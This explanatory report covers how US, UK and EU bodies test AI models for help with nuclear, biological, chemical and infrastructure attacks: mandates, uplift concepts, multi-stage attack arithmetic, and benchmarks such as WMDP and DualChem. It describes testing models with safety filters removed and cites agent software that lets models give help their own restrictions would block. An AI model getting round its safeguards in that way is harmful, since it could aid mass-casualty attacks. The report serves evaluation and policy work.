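# Government tests of whether AI models give help with nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure attacks

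## What governments test for, and who does the testing

Several governments test whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, or attack a power grid, a water plant or other critical infrastructure. Officials, or scientists working for them, give a model questions and tasks and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. In the United States, the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, and a small testing centre in the Department of Commerce do most of this work. Britain and the European Union each have a body with much the same task.

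Much of the American vocabulary comes from *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October of that year. It defines a model as the component of a computer system that produces outputs from inputs. Today's chatbots produce text, computer code or instructions to other software. Red-teaming is structured testing in which people use an attacker's methods to find a system's flaws, including harmful outputs. A testbed is a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", although some of this work runs on classified machines. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons, materials or threats.

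The order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons. The definition was based on a model's capabilities, so it applied even if the developer had added safeguards, such as trained refusals or filters, to stop the model from giving dangerous help. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers can't tell from the refusals alone whether it could give useful answers.

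Developers can do much of this testing alone, and the large ones do, but the main thing they lack is knowledge of weapons. If a model writes three pages on the design of a nuclear device, someone has to judge whether the pages are right. In the United States, the people best able to judge hold security clearances and may not share what they know with a company's uncleared staff. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data. A company that wrote its own answer key would either get it wrong or end up with information it has no right to hold.

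The argument for government testing is weaker for biology and chemistry, where much of the relevant science is in open journals and many of the experts work in universities and industry. Governments still know some things that outsiders don't, such as what hostile states and groups have tried and where they got stuck. That is a reason to add government knowledge to tests that others could also build. The United States came to divide the testing work in a way that reflects this difference between fields.

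### The 2023 order

Section 4.1(b) of the order gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to develop a plan for the department's AI evaluation tools and testbeds. The Secretary also had to carry out the plan by then, as far as the law and the department's budget allowed.

At a minimum, the tools had to evaluate whether a model could generate outputs that "may represent" nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy security threats or hazards. Nonproliferation is the effort to keep weapons, materials and know-how from spreading to states and groups that lack them, so a model could pose a threat of this kind without designing anything, for instance by helping a buyer get around export controls. Critical infrastructure and energy security overlap when the target is a power grid. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without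 a nuclear explosion, are in the order's definition of a dual-use model but not in this list. The omission probably matters little, because the list was only a minimum.

Biden's order also called for tools "capable of assessing near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do, but it didn't specify a method. Such tools need questions and tasks well beyond current models' abilities, because a test that today's best model nearly passes cannot distinguish next year's model from the one after it. Testers might also approximate a future model by training a current one further or giving it better software to work with.

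The department also had to develop guardrails (the order's word for safeguards) to reduce the risks its tests found, so it was responsible for both measuring the danger and designing part of the remedy. The order required it to do both the testing and the guardrail work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". This limit makes sense because working out how a model might help someone make a weapon is close to weapons work.

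None of this obliged a company to hand over a model, so the government needed a company's consent to run its own tests. The compulsory part of Biden's order was section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence. Developers of dual-use models had to report their red-teaming results to the government, including anything they had learned about lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

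The day after the signing, the Department of Energy's *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023) repeated the six categories and announced an office to coordinate AI work across the department's programmes and 17 national laboratories. The most visible product since then is a set of AI testbeds at seven laboratories, described in the department's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. They range from single processors to systems of several hundred linked computers. Some handle open science, some controlled but unclassified information, and some classified data. Teams use them to red-team models for risks that include weapons of mass destruction and cyber attack, and other agencies can use them too. The testbeds were not built specifically for testing weapons risks, and most of the department's account concerns new computer chips and their speed. It covers red-teaming in one paragraph,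 which names no model and gives no results.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told senior officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced models (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). By then, the testing had a basis other than the revoked order.

### Memorandum 25 and the division of labour

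Section 3.3 of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024, set out which agency would test for what. The Department of Commerce's share of the testing went to a centre inside NIST, the US standards agency. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and since autumn 2026 it has been called CAISSI, the name this report uses throughout.

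| Risk | Lead for unclassified tests | Lead for classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | CAISSI | National Security Agency, through its AI Security Center |
| Nuclear and radiological | Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA | Department of Energy, mainly through NNSA |
| Biological and chemical | CAISSI | None named; Energy, Homeland Security and CAISSI to write a roadmap |

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, received the most detailed instructions. Within 120 days it was to seek the ability to test models quickly and systematically, on infrastructure that could run both unclassified tests and tests drawing on Restricted Data. It needed automated evaluations that its staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red-teamers, and the legal and technical means to move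 a company's model into a secure facility. Within 180 days NNSA had to complete a first evaluation of a leading model, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out more of a model's ability. Each year the Department of Energy had to send the President its findings, any corrective action it recommended, and a statement on whether its methods were good enough.

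The memorandum gave NNSA thirty days to evaluate a model, starting when it had the model at the right level of classification. The evaluation therefore depended on a developer agreeing to supply the model. The memorandum repeatedly uses the word "voluntary" in its passages on testing, and Biden set no penalty for refusing.

The government moved more slowly on biology and chemistry. Officials had 210 days to write a roadmap for classified evaluations, in which they had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for the development of offensive weapons. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons outright, so even simulating how a model might help produce one could look bad to other countries. The Department of Energy also had to set up a pilot project with facilities for these tests. Critical infrastructure was one of the six kinds of threat in the 2023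 order, but it got no dedicated test. The Department of Homeland Security would just continue to apply CAISSI's guidance.

Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, welcomed the assignment in the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). She argued that the national laboratories combine scientific and security work in a way no other federal agency can, and that government "has a responsibility to evaluate" what AI might do. The earliest deadline for any of the testing work was 21 February 2025, a month after the administration that set it left office.

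On 20 November 2024 CAISSI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to pool the agencies' expertise. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, CAISSI chairs it, and the first members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, with ten Energy Department laboratories taking part. The members agreed to develop tests together and to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include CBRN, cyber and infrastructure threats and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

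### CAISSI under the Trump administration

The testing continued under other names, although the rhetoric of early 2025 had suggested it might stop. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the centre's title and made it "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). Under his statement, the centre would still lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement did not list nuclear weapons, which Memorandum 25 had also left out of the centre's share of the testing.

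The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, confirmed CAISSI as the lead for evaluating frontier models (the most capable at any given time) for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with help from agencies that have CBRN and cyber expertise. The plan sets out the White House's policy recommendations and places no legal duty on anyone. One recommendation led NIST to relaunch the consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that had developed alongside the centre. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the new version has a task group on chemical and biological security, and that NIST had never published a record of the old consortium's meetings or achievements.

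The agreements with developers matter more in practice because they give the government access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024. The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. The centre may test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers see what the model can do rather than how well it refuses. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through TRAINS, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

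NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that only the companies and the government had used. It does not break the figure down by subject, so the total could consist of forty thorough evaluations of biological and chemical capability, or a few of those and many cyber tests. The count does show that companies have continued to submit models for testing although no law requires them to.

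CAISI looks fragile. It receives $10 million a year, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story that América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

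In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the same story fear that findings on subjects such as biological weapons could be altered or buried to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre money and attention.

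CAISI's latest change of name is the least important of these changes. An order of September 2026 told departments to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the new term covers exactly the same technologies for now. NIST now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it is still industry's primary point of contact. The Super Intelligence Force may matter more. Trump announced this White House group in early October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, including biosecurity, so its conclusions are due in early 2027.

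### What authority NNSA has left

In June 2026 Trump rescinded Memorandum 25, which had given NNSA its testing role. Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" that memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified this on the grounds that the old memorandum was outdated and had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates", and did not mention nuclear testing.

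The replacement has a different subject. It concerns the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use, and how to get more of it to them faster. When it calls for testing and evaluation, it means checking that such a system is reliable and secure enough for government work, which is a separate matter from whether a member of the public could use a commercial model to build a weapon. Its public text never mentions NNSA. (An executive order from the same week does deal with testing models before release, but for cyber capabilities.)

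As of November 2026, the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?* still describes the department as "developing adversarial testing" of models against CBRN threats and cyber threats to the power grid. It cites as authority a national strategy laid out in "Executive Orders, Management Memos, and National Security Memoranda", but names none of them. Since September, "SI" has replaced "AI" nearly everywhere in the text, but this looks like a search-and-replace and is poor evidence that a lawyer has reconsidered the sentence about authority.

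No public source establishes what authority NNSA now uses to test commercial models. It probably needs no special authority. Congress gave NNSA a nonproliferation mission when it created the agency, NSPM-11 expressly preserves departments' existing legal authority, and an agency with a relevant mission and funding can examine a model that a company chooses to provide. If so, Trump removed NNSA's duty to test but not its power to do so. No public instruction now requires it to finish within thirty days, test a fine-tuned version, or report to the President each year on whether its methods are adequate.

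NSPM-11's classified annex, due within 90 days, may also contain a testing assignment that the public text lacks. Section 4(c) directs the Secretary of Energy, among others, to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. Its stated purpose is to protect American models from theft and copying, so it would be a stretch, though not impossible, to read it as covering tests of whether models help with weapons. TRAINS gives NNSA's experts a practical way to take part in CAISI's evaluations, but its own position is uncertain. NIST presented it at its founding as carrying out Memorandum 25, and it is unclear whether "associated guidance" includes it.

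### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name in February 2025. Its researchers test leading models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. In 2024 they and their American counterparts jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Like CAISSI, the institute depends on developers' goodwill, because no statute lets it demand a model or delay a release. But it is far better funded. América TeVé reports that CAISSI receives about an eighth as much, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year for the institute. That gap probably matters more than any difference in their written mandates, because both bodies have to recruit machine-learning engineers and weapons scientists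 and pay for large amounts of computing.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of these bodies with the force of law behind it. Under the AI Act of 2024, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, including by red-teaming, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's revoked order. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists CBRN threats among the risks they must examine. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale or fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement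 powers. The Office can compel a company to let it test a model, whereas NNSA needs the company's agreement, but it has no weapons laboratory or nuclear secrets against which to check answers and so is less able than NNSA to judge what a model writes about nuclear weapons.

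## When an output counts as dangerous

The Federal Register text of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI contained two standards for when a model's output is dangerous. Its instructions to the Department of Energy covered outputs that "may represent" threats. Its definition of a dual-use model gave as its first example a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons.

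An expert can apply the "may represent" wording by reading the model's output. The "barrier" wording requires comparing what a non-expert could do with and without the model. For example, a small model trained on old chemistry textbooks might accurately describe how a class of chemical weapon affects the body. That description may well represent a chemical hazard, since "may" sets a very low bar, but it brings a non-expert who could find the same information in a library no closer to a weapon. Conversely, a model that never discusses weapons but teaches a beginner to diagnose failed experiments could lower the barrier considerably without writing anything a reader would flag.

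### Output, capability, uplift and risk

People who discuss these tests often confuse four ideas. One is a hazardous output, which is text, code or a design that could help someone do serious harm if it is correct and they act on it.

A capability is what a model can do when it is prompted well and nothing restricts its answers. A single output is weak evidence for or against a capability, because a model can produce one good answer in fifty by luck, or refuse a question that it could answer perfectly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes CBRN capability as a hazard, separate from the event (someone releases a CBRN agent) and the consequence (mass injury and death). The same capability could serve medical research, so a model can have it without any harm resulting.

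Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with the model than with the other means they have. It depends on the person as well as the model, so it can't be measured from the model's answers alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word more loosely, with "capability uplift" meaning AI's ability to perform research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. A student who uses AI to finish a literature review in an hour has gained uplift in this looser sense, but may be no more likely to build a weapon.

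Risk also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from a given kind of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is that product with AI minus the same product without it. In the paper's worked example for cyber attacks, about 73 per cent of the added harm came from phishing, email fraud and common malware, rather than from the sophisticated intrusions that look frightening in a demonstration. The researchers acknowledge that most of the inputs are their own rough estimates, so the percentage is weak evidence by itself. Even so, the arithmetic correctly shows that a small uplift across very many attempts can add more harm than a large uplift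 across a few.

Risk also depends on who has access to the model. The same model poses more risk when its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to copy and modify than when it runs only inside the company.

### Hard cases

If a model gives a correct answer that is in any undergraduate textbook, a strict reader would count the output as hazardous. The answer shows a little capability, but it gives almost no uplift to anyone who can find the book. It may still give some to a person who doesn't know which book to open or which pages matter. To measure how much, testers need to compare people who have the model with people who have the internet and a library, not with people who have nothing.

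A confident wrong answer can look much more alarming than the correct textbook answer, and a grader without the right expertise may score it as dangerous. The uplift may be negative for a novice who can't spot the mistake, because he will spend months on a method that can't work. An expert might still save time with a plan that is nine-tenths right, since she can fix the rest. False confidence might also persuade someone to try who would otherwise have given up, which raises the number of attempts while lowering the average chance of success. A botched attempt can hurt bystanders too. A wrong answer can therefore be harmful, although it is no evidence that the model can produce a correct one.

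Harmless answers that become sensitive when combined are harder to classify, because graders normally score each answer individually. Section 4.7 of Biden's order covers the same problem in government data, where a dataset might pose no security risk "in isolation" but might pose one in combination with other available information. Suppose someone asks a model thirty questions, each suitable for a biology seminar. A weapons project may benefit mostly from the selection and order of the answers, which could show which methods belong together and which plausible approaches to leave out. A test that scores each answer separately would still record all thirty as harmless.

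Testers could score the assembled plan instead, but then they have to decide how much of it came from the model. The valuable part is choosing and ordering the questions. A model that does this has the capability that matters, even if it never writes a hazardous sentence, whereas a model that only answers a person's questions has supplied general instruction. The distinction matters more as developers put models in software that lets them break an objective into steps and use other tools. Chan and colleagues cite BioVeil MATRIX, a study of such systems in biology, as evidence that this software can enable help that the bare model's restrictions would have prevented.

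No clear rule sets how much of an attack plan an output must contain to count as dangerous. Counting every part as dangerous would include most of what a biology degree teaches, but a patient user could collect a complete plan in pieces if only complete plans counted. A reasonable compromise is to judge the longest chain of answers that one user could plausibly assemble, though this takes far more expert time than marking answers one by one.

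Some help matters to a novice and hardly at all to a state, which already employs specialists. But which of them gains more can depend on whether the gain is measured in relative or absolute terms. If, to use invented numbers, a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent, that is a tenfold increase but a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. If it also raises a state programme's chance from 80 to 88 per cent, that is an increase of only 1.1 times but a gain of 8 points. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that states may get less relative uplift, yet even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms, because a state can combine them with skilled staff, private data and advanced equipment. They want testers to report uplift separately for different kinds of user. In the example above, a headline of "tenfold uplift" would leave out the state's larger absolute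 gain.

The order's first example covers only non-experts, so it excludes help that matters only to an expert. A novice who can't grow an agent, for example, gains nothing from a suggestion for modifying it. The definition was wider than its examples, though, so a model that gave such help might still have qualified. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls the two dangers "threshold reduction", which makes known agents easier to acquire, and "capability enhancement", which makes existing agents more harmful. Anterola and colleagues complain that many current tests concentrate on novices, which makes it hard to tell how fast the help available to experts is growing. That gap is odd, given that developers' own descriptions of the worst biological outcomes involve expert teams.

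### From a score to a danger

Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on a set of questions about biological weapons. To get from that number to the conclusion that the model makes an attack more likely, one needs five premises:

1. The score reflects real knowledge.
2. That knowledge helps with real tasks.
3. The help relieves a step that was holding the person back.
4. Nothing else would have relieved that step.
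5. People in that position exist, and some of them would try.

If any of these is false, the score is not evidence that the model is dangerous, though the model might still be.

The score may not reflect knowledge, because the model may have seen the questions in training or may guess well from the wording of multiple-choice answers. Test-writers can deal with much of this by keeping questions unpublished and by writing ones whose answers aren't online. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that the meaning of a high score is "highly ambiguous". This seems right as long as the testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's best work, since otherwise a low score may only reflect poor prompting.

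A critic can accept that a model has the relevant knowledge but deny that it helps in practice. Sceptics of biological risk give great weight to tacit knowledge, which is hard to express in words, and particularly to the "somatic" kind, which people acquire by doing the work with their hands. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone would have to physically make and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it was useful.

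Ho and Berg reply that not all tacit knowledge is somatic, and that expert virologists don't seem to rate somatic skill as much more important than the other obstacles. Chan and colleagues also provide some direct evidence that text can replace some manual work. In three laboratory experiments they describe, scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. The laboratory already had the robot and people who could run it, so its situation was very different from that of a novice working at home.

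Good advice still adds little if it doesn't address what is stopping the person. Virologists quoted by Ho and Berg say that making synthetic viruses takes well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. A model's text can't supply a laboratory. But many people already have access to one, and a disgruntled technician might be missing just the sort of knowledge that a model can provide. The same help can therefore be useless to a lone novice but decisive for someone with laboratory access.

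Another objection is that the person could have found the answer with a search engine. Comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet mostly answers this. The post *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* considers what would follow if both groups did well. That would be bad news, but adding safeguards to models would probably not reduce the danger, since people could manage without the models.

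Whether "nothing else" includes other AI models is a harder question. If it does, a developer can defend any release by saying that a rival's model already gives the same help. Every developer could do this, so no model would ever count as providing uplift. OpenAI's definition of its "High" capability level avoids the problem by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. But uplift measured this way overstates what withdrawing one model would achieve.

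Testing a model can't show whether anyone would attempt an attack. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. This could be because hardly anyone capable of such an attack wants to carry one out, but it could equally be because the people who want to aren't capable. If the second explanation is right, making attacks easier would lead to attempts that the past gives no reason to expect. The historical record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though intelligence agencies may know of failed attempts that would help.

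The best reply to the sceptic is that the stakes are high. Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in 2024, told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that any such threat was "low probability, but high impact". The potential impact is a reason to take precautions while the premise is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

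### A project with five stages

One difficult step can hold back a whole project. Suppose a project has five independent stages, all of which must succeed. If four each have a 90 per cent chance of success and the fifth has a 5 per cent chance, the chance of completing the project is 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.05, or about 3.3 per cent.

| Change | Chance of completing the project | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
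| None | 3.3% | 1 |
| One easy stage rises from 90% to 100% | 3.6% | 1.11 |
| All four easy stages rise to 100% | 5.0% | 1.52 |
| The hard stage rises from 5% to 20% | 13.1% | 4 |

Help at a stage can multiply the chance of overall success by at most 1 divided by that stage's present chance, which is 1.11 for an easy stage here and 20 for the hard one. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a test that covers only the easy stages, yet raise the chance of overall success by only about half. Lifting the hard stage from 5 to 8 per cent would raise it more. By contrast, halving the chance of success at any stage, easy or hard, halves the chance of overall success, so defenders can pick whichever stage is easiest to block.

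Most importantly, the example assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that a person's success at one doesn't predict success at another. In practice, people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the rest. Suppose that 5 per cent of those who try are experts who pass every stage, and that nobody else can pass the hard one. The average success rate at each stage can be the same as before, but 5 per cent of people now complete the project, because everyone who passes the hard stage also passes the others. Perfect help with an easy stage now has no effect on overall success, because everyone who needs it fails the hard stage. Help that gets enough non-experts through the hard stage to raise its average success rate to 20 per cent brings overall success to roughly 14.6 per cent. This is 2.9 times the original rate, rather than the 4 times expected if the stages were independent,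 because some of those non-experts still fail an easier stage.

Anterola and colleagues handle this by defining each stage's probability as the chance of passing it given success at all the earlier ones, and by making separate estimates for each skill level. The product of these probabilities is then exactly the overall chance of success, even when the stages are correlated. But improving the success rate at one stage may change the rates at others. If help gets more beginners past stage two, weaker candidates will enter stage three, and the success rate there will probably fall.

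The example also allows only one route through each stage and one attempt at it. If the hard stage has two independent routes, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75 per cent. A model that points out the second route has therefore nearly doubled the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues think that acquiring materials and delivering a weapon each have several routes, so treating each as a single obstacle understates the risk. Repeated attempts can raise the chance even more. Ten independent tries at a 5 per cent stage give a 40 per cent chance of passing it, so help with working out what went wrong could be more useful than help with the original plan.

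### Finding the limiting step

In a real case, the analyst has to identify the stages and work out which one is hard. The National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) gave the Department of Defense a framework for judging how worrying a new biological capability is. Its four factors are how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the people involved would need, and how far defenders could limit the harm. The framework is meant partly to identify bottlenecks and barriers whose removal would change the level of concern. As in the five-stage calculation, the analyst asks how removing each obstacle would affect the whole project, but without using numbers. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) extended the work to AI tools for biology.

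The Department of Homeland Security looked for the limiting step in its 2024 study of AI. Biden's order had given the department 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN threats. Callahan's office completed a 24-page report in late April, according to MeriTalk, and the department published it in June. The office concentrated on chemical and biological threats, where it thought AI was further along, and left nuclear and radiological threats to a classified Department of Energy report. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the office's warning about "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

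Callahan told Nover that there were still "chokepoints" because physically creating such a weapon remained hard. In July 2024 she told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that AI had "not yet" made it easier to create a chemical or biological threat, although she expected it to lower barriers for everybody. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports her office's concern that cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, could weaken the physical chokepoint by letting someone develop weapons components unnoticed. Callahan's remedy was "pathway defeat", which means stopping an attacker at any stage, even when they are still forming ideas, so a defender need not block the hardest stage.

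One of the report's recommendations fits less well with Callahan's finding, which was about uplift. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes a proposal for federal standards made up of lines of questioning and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", and says it is unclear what this would involve. Such a threshold would apply to outputs, so a model could have given many unacceptable responses in 2024 without making her finding false.

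Since then, people have argued about how firm the physical bottleneck is. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and treat information as the main barrier only at the start. Later stages require materials, practical skill, equipment and a way past screening. Existing tests mostly cover the planning stage and parts of the work on enhancing an agent, while formulation and delivery have no agreed tests. In the terms of the five-stage example, the most carefully tested stages are probably those with the least left to gain.

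Biological risk researchers also can't check the probabilities they assign to each stage of an attack against experience. Cyber researchers can run attacks on practice networks and count how many succeed, but biological estimates are structured guesses by experts. The sceptical paper *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that policy should aim for more precise threat models and well-controlled empirical tests, and should not rely on or mandate assessments that lack rigour. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) separates "real uplift risk" from knowledge-based uplift because there is a large gap between describing a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without relevant expertise. The human trials that Chan and colleagues review broadly fit this distinction, since AI helped people more with computer-based tasks than with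 laboratory work.

Other biologists think the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, and report that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't guarantee that a novice would succeed, but it weakens the claim that the crucial steps can't be put into words. Anterola and colleagues think the physical barriers hold for now, but that design tools and laboratory automation are eroding them, so the reassurance is "a monitored, time-limited assumption". This is the most convincing of the three views. If a robot takes over the hardest manual stage, the remaining difficulty is writing its instructions, which is the kind of task that models do well. A knowledge test that was a poor guide to danger in 2024 could then become a good one, even with the same questions.

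## Question sets and automated scoring

The cheapest way to test a model for dangerous knowledge is to give it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and have software mark the answers. Experts write the benchmark only once, and testers can then run it on every new model and compare the scores.

DualChem, released in October 2026, is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. CAISSI developed it with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for businesses and governments. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on questions about subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. The models generally got about 50 per cent right, and the best about 67 per cent. They usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dual-use, meaning that the information could be used for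 good or harm.

All these figures come from Scale, and no technical paper on DualChem appears to be public. FedScoop doesn't name the models, explain how answers were marked, or give a margin of error or a score for human chemists. Scale also gains if the test looks both alarming and useful, because that would help it sell others. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said it could "build this over and over again" in other fields, though he added that the government must analyse the results and set policy itself. The figures may well be right, but someone other than Scale should reproduce them before anyone bases policy on them.

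### From threat model to question

A benchmark should start with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and by what steps. A clear example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) split a biological weapons project into having the idea, designing the agent, building it, testing it and releasing it, with a return to design after a failed test. They then chose areas of knowledge that an attacker would need along the way.

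Li and colleagues couldn't publish WMDP questions about the most dangerous knowledge, because the answer key would itself help an attacker. They instead wrote proxy questions about knowledge that an attacker would need first, that is closely related to the dangerous material, or that forms one component of it. This works only if models that do well on the proxies also do well on the unpublished material. Li and colleagues report that models with lower WMDP scores were less capable of malicious use, which gives some support to this assumption. But they included little about releasing pandemic agents, because they considered the subject too sensitive. Public benchmarks will often have this kind of gap, which matters most if the missing stage is the one that most limits an attacker.

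WMDP was also meant to help developers remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, a technique called unlearning. A developer who uses the same public questions to guide the removal and to check it could lower the score without removing the neighbouring knowledge for which the questions are proxies.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each WMDP question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The 4,157 questions in the paper cost over $200,000, or roughly $48 each.

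According to Scale, DualChem has realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Experts also assessed how severe a dual-use concern each question raised, and the models' assessments often differed from theirs.

A score is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the ChemBench Paper* says that the chemists who built ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark, had to test colleagues to find out whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent would be impressive. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reports that the best of 31 models, OpenAI's o1, scored twice as high as the best of 19 human specialists, and that even the weakest model beat the average chemist.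 A typical DualChem score of 50 per cent could therefore be well above or well below what a working chemist would get.

### What a model knows and what it will answer

A model can lose marks because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer. The best score on DualChem was 67 per cent and a typical score was 50 per cent. Different refusal rates probably don't explain the whole gap, given how readily the models answered, but in principle they could. A model that would get 67 per cent right if it answered everything would score about 50 per cent if it refused a quarter of the questions at random and refusals counted as wrong. Scale would need to publish accuracy and refusals separately to show how much of the gap comes from refusals.

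SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reports refusals separately from accuracy on the questions a model answers. In April 2026 it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the developer's biological content filter switched off. On a test about high-concern human pathogens, the model scored 64.7 per cent and refused almost no questions. The older GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4 both did better on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent of the questions and Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent.

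The score on answered questions, which SecureBio calls "refusal-corrected", is a fair estimate of capability only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. If a model refuses 35 questions out of 100 and gets 45 of the other 65 right, its corrected score is 69 per cent, but its true ability on the full set could be anywhere between 45 and 80 per cent. If it refuses 90 per cent of the questions, the corrected score is nearly useless as a guide to the whole test.

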